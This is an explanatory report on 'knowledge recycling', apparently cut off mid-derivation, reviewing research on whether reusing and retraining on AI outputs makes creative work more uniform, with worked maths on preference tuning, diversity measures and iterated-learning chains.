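# Knowledge recycling: what happens to creativity when AI outputs are reused and retrained on

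## What is knowledge recycling, and what is it said to do to creativity?

Knowledge recycling is the repeated reuse of AI outputs to produce human work, generate more AI outputs or train new models. A student might build an essay on a chatbot's outline, or a company might train its next model on web pages that an earlier model wrote. Several authors predict that as this reuse spreads, creative work will become more uniform and people will lose some of their creative skill. They warn that the shared stock of ideas could eventually stop growing.

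The outputs come from generative models, AI systems that learn patterns from examples and produce new text, images or sound. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is trained on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Freethink's *"Model collapse" threatens to kill progress on generative AIs* explains that the model learns from this text to predict which word is most likely to come next. To write, the model gives each possible next word a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "the lighthouse keeper was", the word "old" might get a probability of 0.3 and "left-handed" 0.001, so the model's stories would describe keepers as old far more often than left-handed. Developers usually add preference tuning, further training that pushes the model towards answers people rate highly.

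### Where the prediction comes from

A 2026 scoping review, which maps the research on how digital technology harms human thinking, reports that theoretical models predict cumulative atrophy and ecosystem-level homogenisation through "knowledge recycling", leading to stagnation in both individual and collective creativity. Atrophy here means a lasting fall in a person's unaided creative ability through lack of practice. Homogenisation means that the works in a collection become more alike, and "ecosystem-level" means that this happens across all the people and AI systems whose work feeds into each other's.

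The reviewers cite four works for this, but "theoretical models" overstates what they are. Aru (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity*, argues without equations or simulations that AI may weaken skills, crowd out personal knowledge and narrow the range of ideas. León-Domínguez (2024), in *Potential cognitive risks of generative transformer-based AI chatbots*, proposes three hypotheses about the minds of future generations and describes the article as theoretical. George, Baskar and Srikaanth (2024), in *The Erosion of Cognitive Skills in the Technological Age*, review writing on technology in general, including calculators and smartphones, and their abstract gives figures for declining reasoning skills without naming the studies behind them. Peschl (2024), in *Human innovation and the creative agency of the world*, draws on theories that tie thinking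 to a body acting in the world, and makes a philosophical case that AI keeps feeding poorly creative copies of existing knowledge back into the global knowledge base.

Of the four papers, only Peschl's *Generative AI Risks Entering an Uncreative Vicious Circle* focuses on recycling, and the phrase "knowledge recycling" appears in an undated preview of it. Aru never uses the phrase and does not discuss retraining. León-Domínguez writes of "neuronal recycling", but this is a hypothesis about how the brain restructures itself to take in new cultural tools, not about reusing AI text. The full chain from reuse through atrophy to stagnation therefore looks more like the reviewers' own synthesis than something any one of the four papers was meant to show. A verbal argument can give the direction of a change, but not its speed or where it will stop.

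The review covers 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, on subjects from television to chatbots. The reviewers looked only for documented harms and excluded papers without a clear claim of a negative effect, so their collection cannot show how often researchers looked for harm and found none. They also did not assess the quality of the studies. Only 21 of the empirical papers came from their dedicated search for work on AI, last updated in August 2025. They discarded many other papers during that search, mainly because they contained claims of harm without evidence or only repeated earlier work.

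The bigger problem is that nearly all of the 21 AI studies observed people only once, and only two included anything that lasted for weeks. Cumulative atrophy would take months or years to develop, so these studies could hardly have detected it. The reviewers describe the shift they see in AI's risks as preliminary and call for long-term studies.

### Four links in the chain

The prediction depends on four claims that are easier to assess separately: AI outputs resemble one another, people and machines reuse them, people practise their own skills less, and the shared stock of ideas stops growing.

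The claim that ideas become more alike has the most direct support. Aru argues that when many people use the same tool, they draw on the same pool of information and their ideas converge. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which pooled 61 measured effects from 19 studies and found a statistically significant but small homogenisation effect.

How far outputs converge across a society should also depend on how many different models people use. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from biology, to calculate the effective number of distinct models. Its standard form is D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is model i's share of the total. Four models with equal shares give D = 4. If one of the four produces 97% of the text and the others 1% each, D falls to about 1.2.

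The prediction depends on reuse because a small effect matters more if it compounds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a stock of ideas starts with 100 units of variety and each round of reuse removes 5% of what remains. After ten rounds, about 60 units are left. But if people also add 5 new units each round, the stock stays at 100, and if they add 2, it falls towards 40 and levels off. The inflow of new ideas therefore matters as much as the loss per round in determining whether variety slowly declines, settles at a lower level or stays the same.

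Loss of practice could reduce that inflow. If people hand the creative part of a task to a machine (psychologists call this cognitive offloading), they may become less able to do it themselves. León-Domínguez told Dolan (2024), in *Catastrophic effects*, that calculators and search engines only helped with part of a problem, whereas ChatGPT can supply the whole plan.

Homogenisation can happen without atrophy, though. A hundred skilled novelists who all take their plots from one chatbot would write similar books without having lost any skill, and the variety could return as soon as they stopped. If they had lost skill, the variety could not return so quickly. Evidence that works are becoming more alike therefore does not show that people are becoming less creative.

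The claim of stagnation, the strongest of the four, does not follow from resemblance either. If a library that used to gain ten original books a year now gains ten original books and ninety nearly interchangeable ones, its new books are more alike on average, but its stock of ideas grows as fast as before. Growth would stop only if original books stopped arriving or readers stopped finding them among the others. Some theorists expect the opposite of stagnation. *The Variance Paradox* (2025), for example, argues that AI reduces diversity but increases novelty.

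### Three loops

"Recycling" also covers three different processes. For example, a blogger might ask a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe and post the answer. If another chatbot finds the post and rewrites it for someone else, that is reuse, which changes neither the model nor the person. If a developer collects the page, along with billions of others, to train its next model, that is retraining, which changes the model. If a beginner learns to cook from the post and later invents soups based on it, that is human learning, which changes the person.

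Reuse is already routine. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes pipelines in which software summarises images into text and turns text back into images, while people often choose among AI-generated options instead of starting from scratch. It also reports that a new article on the web is now more likely to come from an AI than from a person. This loop can have an effect without any training. A researcher quoted in Tangermann's *AI Is Causing Cultural Stagnation, Researchers Find* says "Nothing was learned" of a convergence that came from repeated use alone.

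Developers trained the first widely used language models on text that people had written, but Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* points out that the web they collect from now holds a large amount of synthetic data, or material produced by models. The fear is that retraining on this data will lead to model collapse, which *Future of AI Models* (2025) defines as a gradual loss of diversity and meaning over successive generations of models. Peschl adds that developers also recycle a model's output when they train it on the answers its users liked, even if nobody ever posts those answers online.

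Reuse and retraining can occur together. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) uses the term "epistemic recursion" for a web-wide cycle in which AI agents retrieve AI-written pages, combine them into new pages and publish those for other agents to find. It distinguishes this from model collapse, which it treats as occurring within a single training pipeline.

Human learning is the hardest loop to observe because it happens in people's heads. According to *Doom Researching*, someone who absorbs hours of AI output every week without reworking it moves closer to the centre of what is already known and adds nothing at the edges. Peterson calls the collective result knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the ideas in active human circulation. Other authors use the term somewhat differently. For example, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* also includes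 the possibility that the few surviving ideas are wrong.

A developer that removed every AI-written sentence from its training data would break the retraining loop, but chatbots would still rewrite each other's recipes and beginners would still learn from those recipes. The loops also run at different speeds. An agent can reuse a page within seconds, a new model takes months to build, and a generation of cooks takes decades to train. An experiment on one loop is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

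### Measuring quality and variety

The standard definition of creativity, which Aru takes from the psychologists Runco and Jaeger, is that it "requires both originality and effectiveness". This excludes a random string of words, which is original but does not work as a poem, as well as a copied sonnet, which works but is not original. Aru accepts that a chatbot's haiku can meet both conditions, and therefore discusses proposals to add a condition about the maker, such as authenticity, intention or satisfaction in having made the work. One advantage of the standard definition for research is that judges can apply it to a finished work without knowing who or what produced it.

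However, it applies to one work at a time. Collective diversity is how varied a set of works is, regardless of the quality of each.

One common way to put a number on collective diversity is embedding similarity, a score for how close two works are in meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

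similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. To describe a whole collection, researchers can score every pair and take the average. A higher average means lower diversity.

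In an invented example, three people each write a story alone and then another with help from the same chatbot. Judges rate every story out of ten.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of stories A, B and C | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Average rating | 5 | 6 |
| Similarity of A–B, A–C and B–C | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The average story's rating rose by a full point, but the stories became more similar to one another. Judges who read them one at a time would notice only the improvement. The writers would also have little reason to give up the chatbot, since none of them did worse with it and the loss of variety appears only when someone compares the stories. Ratings could have risen without the stories becoming more similar if the chatbot had given each writer a very different idea.

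Two stories about lighthouses will get a fairly close similarity score even if their plots have nothing in common, because subject matter counts towards the score. A different embedding model may also give the same pair a different score. A score of 0.45 therefore means little unless the same embedding model has been used to compare two groups of stories written to the same prompt, one with AI and one without.

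## Does a single round of AI help make creative work more alike?

In most experiments so far, a single round of AI help has made creative work more alike, though the size of the effect depends on the task and on how researchers measure similarity. The usual explanation is that a chatbot gives everyone similar suggestions and people stay close to them. Some researchers have therefore compared text written by models with text written by people, while others have given a model to only some of the writers in a study.

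### Models answering alone

If work becomes more alike only because everyone uses the same chatbot, writers could restore variety by using different ones. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) examined this by giving 22 language models and 102 people three standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next one to come to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

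Wenger and Kenett limited their main comparison to seven models, each from a different developer, because models from the same developer may resemble each other through shared training data or design. They measured the distance between two respondents' answers as one minus the similarity of the answers' embeddings, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Mean distance between models | Mean distance between people | Originality of models | Originality of people |
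|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the third. But the models' answers differed much less from one another on all three tests, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. If the distances between answers follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 2.2 standard deviations means that two people's answers would be further apart than two models' answers about 94% of the time.

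Some of this gap may come from how models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers on the Alternative Uses Task, the gap halved to 1.1 standard deviations, which is still large. They also found that five of Meta's Llama models were hardly more alike than the seven unrelated models (average distances of 0.441 and 0.445), so switching to another company's chatbot might add little variety. But seven models, which make only 21 pairs, are a small sample of the models people could choose from.

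*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, and describes 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered 100 requests, chosen from a set of 26,070, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

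A similarity score of 0.8 means little on its own because a shared subject raises scores. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this as a guide to the scale, not a proper baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using pairs of the same models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

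In the data from Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs from the same request scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Much, but not all, of the resemblance therefore comes from answering the same question.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had an AI label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. The rest were mostly rare images such as candles and glaciers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most subjects would give a less extreme result.

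People have also been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knew how often people today would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online survey to find out, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, supply a human comparison for other tasks. They measure coverage, the share of human answers that a model comes close to:

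coverage = (human answers with at least one model answer within distance ε) / (all human answers)

ε is the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour among the other human answers. Suppose four people, asked for uses for a rope, suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. If a model suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing, its answers are close to three of the four human answers, so its coverage is 0.75.

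Yang and colleagues tested five openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models covered on average 35% of people's uses for a rope, 39% of their lists of unrelated words and 47% of their Harry Potter fan fiction. A second set of human answers of the same size covered about 89% in each case. Comparing answers from many people with answers from one model is a fair test of collective diversity, because thousands of people do put similar requests to the same model, although one person asked thousands of times would also start to repeat themselves.

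Between 94% and 98% of the models' answers were close to at least one human answer, a higher share than for the second group of people. The models stayed near the middle of the human range and missed more of the answers at its edges. The fan fiction passages they came close to were more likely to feature Harry or Hermione, Hogwarts and dialogue, while the passages they missed were more likely to have sentence fragments and characters from outside the series. Some of the difference in fan fiction may come from the set-up, since the models wrote complete stories to order and the human passages came from a fan site.

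### Why the answers converge

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to models' overlapping collections of web pages, their shared task of predicting the next word, and their similar tuning afterwards. Shared data could explain why models from different companies have learned the same clichés, but not why a model also trained on thousands of unusual metaphors so rarely uses them. Preference tuning offers a more specific explanation.

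In a common form of preference tuning, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If p(y) is the probability of answer y before tuning, q(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

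Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(q(y) / p(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

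Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Preference tuning therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a request for a metaphor, a typical one with a probability of 60% and an unusual one with a probability of 40%. The typical answer gets a reward bonus of 0.5, and β is 0.25. Its multiplier is exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.39, while the unusual answer's multiplier is 1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become about 92% and 8%. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 52% to 85%.

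The result depends on β as well as the bonus. With β at 1, the same bonus would give a split of 71% and 29%. If both answers earned the same reward, the split would stay at 60% and 40% whatever β was. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, but it turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often an answer appears.

Such differences may not reflect what people want. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers to 50 requests and compared the ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched people's average ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. So a reward model could mistakenly give one of two equally liked answers the extra 0.5, and tuning would turn that into a split of 92 to 8.

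Random errors in reward models would make each AI model repeat itself, but different models would favour different answers. Models from different companies would give similar answers only if their reward models shared the same biases. That could happen if raters everywhere prefer familiar phrasing or if companies use similar rating data.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which found that tuning a model on human feedback reduces diversity compared with training it to imitate example answers. This supports the idea that tuning on human feedback is one cause of the resemblance between companies' models, but it does not show how much of the resemblance is due to that tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave that question open and list training data, memorisation and contamination by other models' outputs as other possible causes.

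### People writing with AI

Using a repetitive chatbot doesn't necessarily make people's writing more alike, because they can ignore or change its suggestions. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. They could not copy and paste the ideas. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

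Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing at first which writers had been able to use AI. On a nine-point scale, novelty ratings were 5.4% (about 0.2 points) higher for writers with access to one AI idea and 8.1% (about 0.3 points) higher for those with access to five, on an average of 3.8. Usefulness ratings, which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher.

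AI help mostly benefited people who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task beforehand. With five ideas available, their stories were 10.7% more novel, which brought them up to the level of the stronger writers. The highest scorers gained almost nothing.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group and multiplied the score by 100. Scores were 0.87 points higher in the group with one idea and 0.72 points higher in the group with five. The paper also gives these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, which could easily be misread as meaning that the stories became about a tenth more similar. They are percentages of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which spanned 8.10 points:

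0.87 / 8.10 = 0.107

So AI help made the average story more typical by about a tenth of the range between the least and most typical unaided stories. This comparison is fragile because the range depends on only two extreme stories. One very odd unaided story would have widened it and made the same increase look smaller.

Access to AI also made the stories more similar to the AI's ideas. Unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.85 to an AI idea on the same topic, and access to AI raised this by a little over 4 points. This is consistent with anchoring, in which writers start from the model's idea and do not move far enough away from it.

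People who work without AI often have another person to talk to, so writing alone may be the wrong comparison. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai and Beaty randomly assigned people to 68 pairs of two humans or 72 pairs of one human and GPT-4o. The pairs did the Alternative Uses Task and wrote short stories, with partners taking turns to respond first. The apparent advantage of the pairs with AI came mainly from GPT-4o writing more. People paired with GPT-4o gave less creative responses than people paired with another person, and the human pairs worked together more effectively over time.

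Lai and Beaty also found that the pairs with AI produced ideas no more original or diverse than the human pairs did. This is weaker evidence of homogenisation than Doshi and Hauser's result, because it shows a lack of improvement rather than a loss. It does count against the hope that an AI partner adds more variety than a human one would.

The effect on individuals may also depend on how hard the task is. A review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reports that a model inspired people and made them more creative on simple tasks, but made them less creative on complex ones because people fixated on its suggestions. The review adds that researchers have not shown that a single anchoring mechanism explains both this fixation and the loss of variety across groups.

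### Why two meta-analyses disagree about the size of the effect

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced more creative ideas than people who worked without it (Hedges' g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

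*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), covers only homogenisation. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average of d = 0.334, where d is the same measure without the correction. The signs differ only because one team measured diversity and the other resemblance.

| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
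|---|---|---|
| Evidence on variety | 6 effects from 4 studies | 61 effects from 19 studies |
| Average effect | 0.86 less diverse | 0.33 more alike |
| Chance that a score from the AI group shows more resemblance than one from the other group | 73% | 59% |

The last row assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A chance of 50% would mean no effect.

Only 1,017 of the 8,214 participants took part in the four studies that measured diversity, so the larger estimate is less solid than the total makes it look. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40. One of the six effects is an outlier, and without it the average shrinks to −0.66. One of the four studies compares short stories by people with stories by 60 language models. Holzner and colleagues also use it in their comparison of AI with humans, but not in their analysis of how creative people are when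 they work with AI, so it may be better evidence about models writing alone than about people working with AI.

The kind of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger homogenisation when the task limited what people could write about than in divergent-thinking tests with few limits. The four studies behind the larger estimate all used more limited tasks: short stories, research proposals and business ideas. The 19 studies behind the smaller one included both kinds.

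One plausible reason is that a narrow task has only a few obvious answers. If a hundred people need a business idea for the same market, a chatbot may give many of them the same one. If they need ten unrelated nouns, they can get a few of the same suggestions and still have most of the dictionary to choose from. Wenger and Kenett's results for models alone fit this pattern, because the gap between models and people was smallest on the Divergent Association Task, which gives no starting word or object.

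The smaller figure is the better estimate of the average effect because it is based on far more evidence, but a company that uses AI to collect product ideas should expect a larger effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer also report signs that work may remain more alike after people stop using AI, and that the effect may appear outside the laboratory.

### Newer models, varied requests and missed style

Most of the experiments with people used models that companies have since replaced. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for about half of the comparisons that Holzner and colleagues collected. The evidence on models alone is more recent. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same level that Jiang and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different requests, so the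 comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that newer models give more varied answers. Yang and colleagues also did not find that larger models consistently covered more of the human range than smaller ones from the same family.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment may have exaggerated the convergence, because it sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer on a topic. People who describe their own interests, or argue with the chatbot, might get more varied ideas. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* tests this objection by extending the experiment with ten AI personas, which generated 300 story plots. It concludes that such personas can reduce this convergence.

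The original result therefore applies most directly to products that send the same hidden instructions for every user. But small differences in wording may not be enough to prevent similar outputs, because Jiang and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated whole phrases when given paraphrases of the same request.

Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of style and voice. Yang and colleagues asked two people and two AI judges to check 600 pairs of texts. When a model's fan fiction counted as close to a human passage, the judges found the two clearly similar in style only 43% of the time, compared with 70% for the closest pairs of human passages. The models' coverage of 0.47 may therefore be too high, because some of the passages counted as covered have a style that the model did not match.

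Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite error, in which metaphors with different ideas can still score above 0.8. They recommend testing similarity scores against human judgements before relying on any threshold. Until someone does this on a large scale, counts of ideas, such as the share of metaphors that mention a river, are easier to interpret.

### How far prompts and training can restore variety

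The simplest remedy is to raise the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose less likely words more often. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If a model applied this to whole answers, a temperature of 2 would turn the 92 and 8 in the earlier example into 77 and 23. But models apply it to one word at a time, so a high temperature can also produce nonsense.

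When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50 for uses of a rope and from 0.40 to 0.53 for fan fiction. The share of rope answers that were close to a human answer fell from 97% to 92%. Even at 1.0, the models covered much less than a second group of people did.

Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2 and added min-p sampling, which drops words that are much less likely than the model's top choice. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity, so its failure here is weak evidence about other methods.

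Changing the instructions works better, though it doesn't make models as varied as people. Wenger and Kenett told models that they were creative assistants about to take a creativity test, and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about 42% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the added variety may come from changing the usual instructions at all, rather than from asking for creativity.

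Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics. The strongest told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the answers' embeddings then varied in effectively 120 directions, up from 44. Among answers that an AI could classify, the strongest rewordings reduced the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%.

However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The number of answers the AI could not classify also roughly doubled, which makes the count less reliable. Rewording clearly makes the most common answer less dominant and varies the language, but it may not add many ideas. The researchers did not check whether the more varied metaphors were good.

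In verbalized sampling, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and then picks among them at random according to those probabilities. In the two-answer example, five separate requests would all return the typical metaphor about 65% of the time. Asking for a list leads the model to give more than its most likely answer, because a good list doesn't repeat one item. If the stated probabilities are closer to 60 and 40 than to 92 and 8, picking at random also recovers some of the variety that tuning removed.

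Schaeffer and colleagues cite the method among several prompt-based approaches that raise measured diversity. Two users who send the same request may still get similar lists, so the benefit across users depends on whether they choose different items.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also change how they train models, because users would then get more varied answers without knowing any tricks. One way is to give unusual but good answers a larger reward. In the earlier example, cutting the typical answer's advantage from 0.5 to 0.25 would change the split from 92/8 to 80/20. Doubling β would have the same effect on this pair, but it would also weaken everything else that preference tuning does, including steering the model away from false or harmful answers.

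Jiang and colleagues cite several proposals for training models to give more diverse outputs but did not test any. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider the call for expensive retraining premature. They point out that companies can already reword prompts without users having to do anything.

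## What happens when AI outputs are fed back in as new inputs?

When AI outputs are fed back in as inputs, later outputs usually drift towards familiar themes or a narrower range of tone, even if nobody retrains the models. A preference that barely shows in one answer can build up over many rounds. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant, human or machine, works from the previous one's output. Adding people to a chain can restore some variety, but this depends on what they do and on whether an AI rewrites their work afterwards.

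### Loops between images and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2026), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected two models in a loop. One model turned a text prompt into an image, and the other captioned it. The caption became the next prompt, and the loop ran without human intervention. Fortune describes a chain that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and trying to sell a fragile peace deal. It ended with an empty formal room with fancy furnishings and red curtains.

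Each step of such a loop loses some details and adds others. A caption might mention a man at a desk in an ornate office but leave out the peace deal, so the next image cannot show it. The image model fills in whatever the caption leaves open, and tends to use what was common in its training data. If the next picture shows more of the room and less of the man, the next caption may mention only the room. After that, the prime minister would reappear only by chance.

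The starting prompts were diverse, but the chains ended in a small set of scenes, such as atmospheric cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of computer programs that AI repeatedly rewrites, reports that the 700 chains converged on 12 dominant motifs. The chains used seven temperature settings, so adding randomness did not prevent the convergence.

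Ahmed Elgammal, the computer scientist who wrote the Fortune article, points out that people also lose details when they describe a picture or draw one from a description. So some of the convergence may come from switching between pictures and words, whether people or AI models do it. A matching chain of human illustrators and caption writers would show how much the AI models add to it.

The loss is less complete in other image loops. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started its image chains from photographs of six subjects. In chains that started with a toilet, fewer than 40% of the images from the tenth round onwards showed one. Fire hydrants faded similarly, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. Some chains also cycled back to images much like earlier ones.

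In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between one image and the next in a chain was mostly above 0.75 from the second round onwards. This shows that the chains settled quickly, but not that they became like one another, since each could have settled on a different picture. The count of 12 motifs is better evidence of homogenisation because it comes from comparing chains that started from different prompts.

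### Telephone games with language models

Text chains make it easier to measure what changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 texts written by people. They told six language models to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text they received, and used each output as the next input for 50 rounds. They ran five chains for each combination of text, model and task, for a total of 1,800.

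They tracked four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity fell close to zero very quickly. Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts, but more when they had greater freedom. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Text on a web full of different models would therefore not necessarily drift in one direction.

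To estimate where each property was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line between the starting text's score and the score after 50 rounds:

final score = I + s × initial score

If the line's slope, s, is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point, called an attractor, at I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 6 and s is 0.5 for reading difficulty, a text that starts at 20 would score 16 after 50 rounds and 14 after 100, while one that starts at 4 would score 8 and then 10, so both approach 12.

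Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. However, a straight line with a slope other than 1 always has exactly one fixed point, so the method cannot describe a property that splits into two groups. Positivity split this way in the chains with Llama 3 models.

The attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. One likely reason is that a rephrased text has to keep its original meaning, whereas a model that continues a text passes on only the continuation, so the original can disappear within a round or two. In tests with one Llama model, a higher temperature strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it. Preference tuning strengthened the attraction for toxicity but weakened it for difficulty.

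A test of one round can miss what happens later. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's first outputs were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine rounds Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Two polite texts can contain entirely different ideas, so a drift towards politeness is not the same as a loss of ideas.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase 450 opening sentences, from material about books, film scripts and news articles, for 50 rounds. When the models always picked the most likely next word, the chains soon began to repeat themselves. One Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue."

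Choosing words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, produced many more distinct sentences. So did alternating between different instructions or between two models from different companies, although some sentences still came back. Randomness made little difference in the image loops, but the results may differ because Geng and colleagues counted any change of wording as a new sentence, even replacing "begin" with "start". Randomness can keep the wording of a chain changing while its theme stays the same.

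### Why a chain forgets where it started

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) explained this kind of drift mathematically in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*. In their model, each learner sees some data d from the previous learner, such as a few sentences, and guesses the hypothesis h that produced it, such as a rule of grammar. All learners share the same prior, p(h), which is how likely they consider each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing the data, they update it with Bayes' rule:

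p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

The result is called the posterior. Each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

Suppose that the learners at some point in many parallel chains hold hypotheses in the same proportions as the prior. The data they pass on then have the probabilities p(d), and the chance that the next learner picks hypothesis h is:

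Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

Both sums run over all possible data, and the last step works because the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1. The next learners therefore hold hypotheses in the same proportions as the previous ones. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle, the proportions approach the prior from any starting point. The influence of the original material therefore fades, leaving only what the learners assumed before they saw it.

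A loop with two motifs shows how this works. Suppose that in each round an image of motif A turns into B 10% of the time, while B turns into A 2% of the time. If aₙ is the share of chains showing A after n rounds, then:

aₙ₊₁ = 0.90 aₙ + 0.02 (1 − aₙ) = 0.02 + 0.88 aₙ

The share stops changing when a = 0.02 / 0.12, or one sixth. Before that, each round reduces the distance from one sixth by 12%:

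aₙ = 1/6 + (a₀ − 1/6) × 0.88ⁿ

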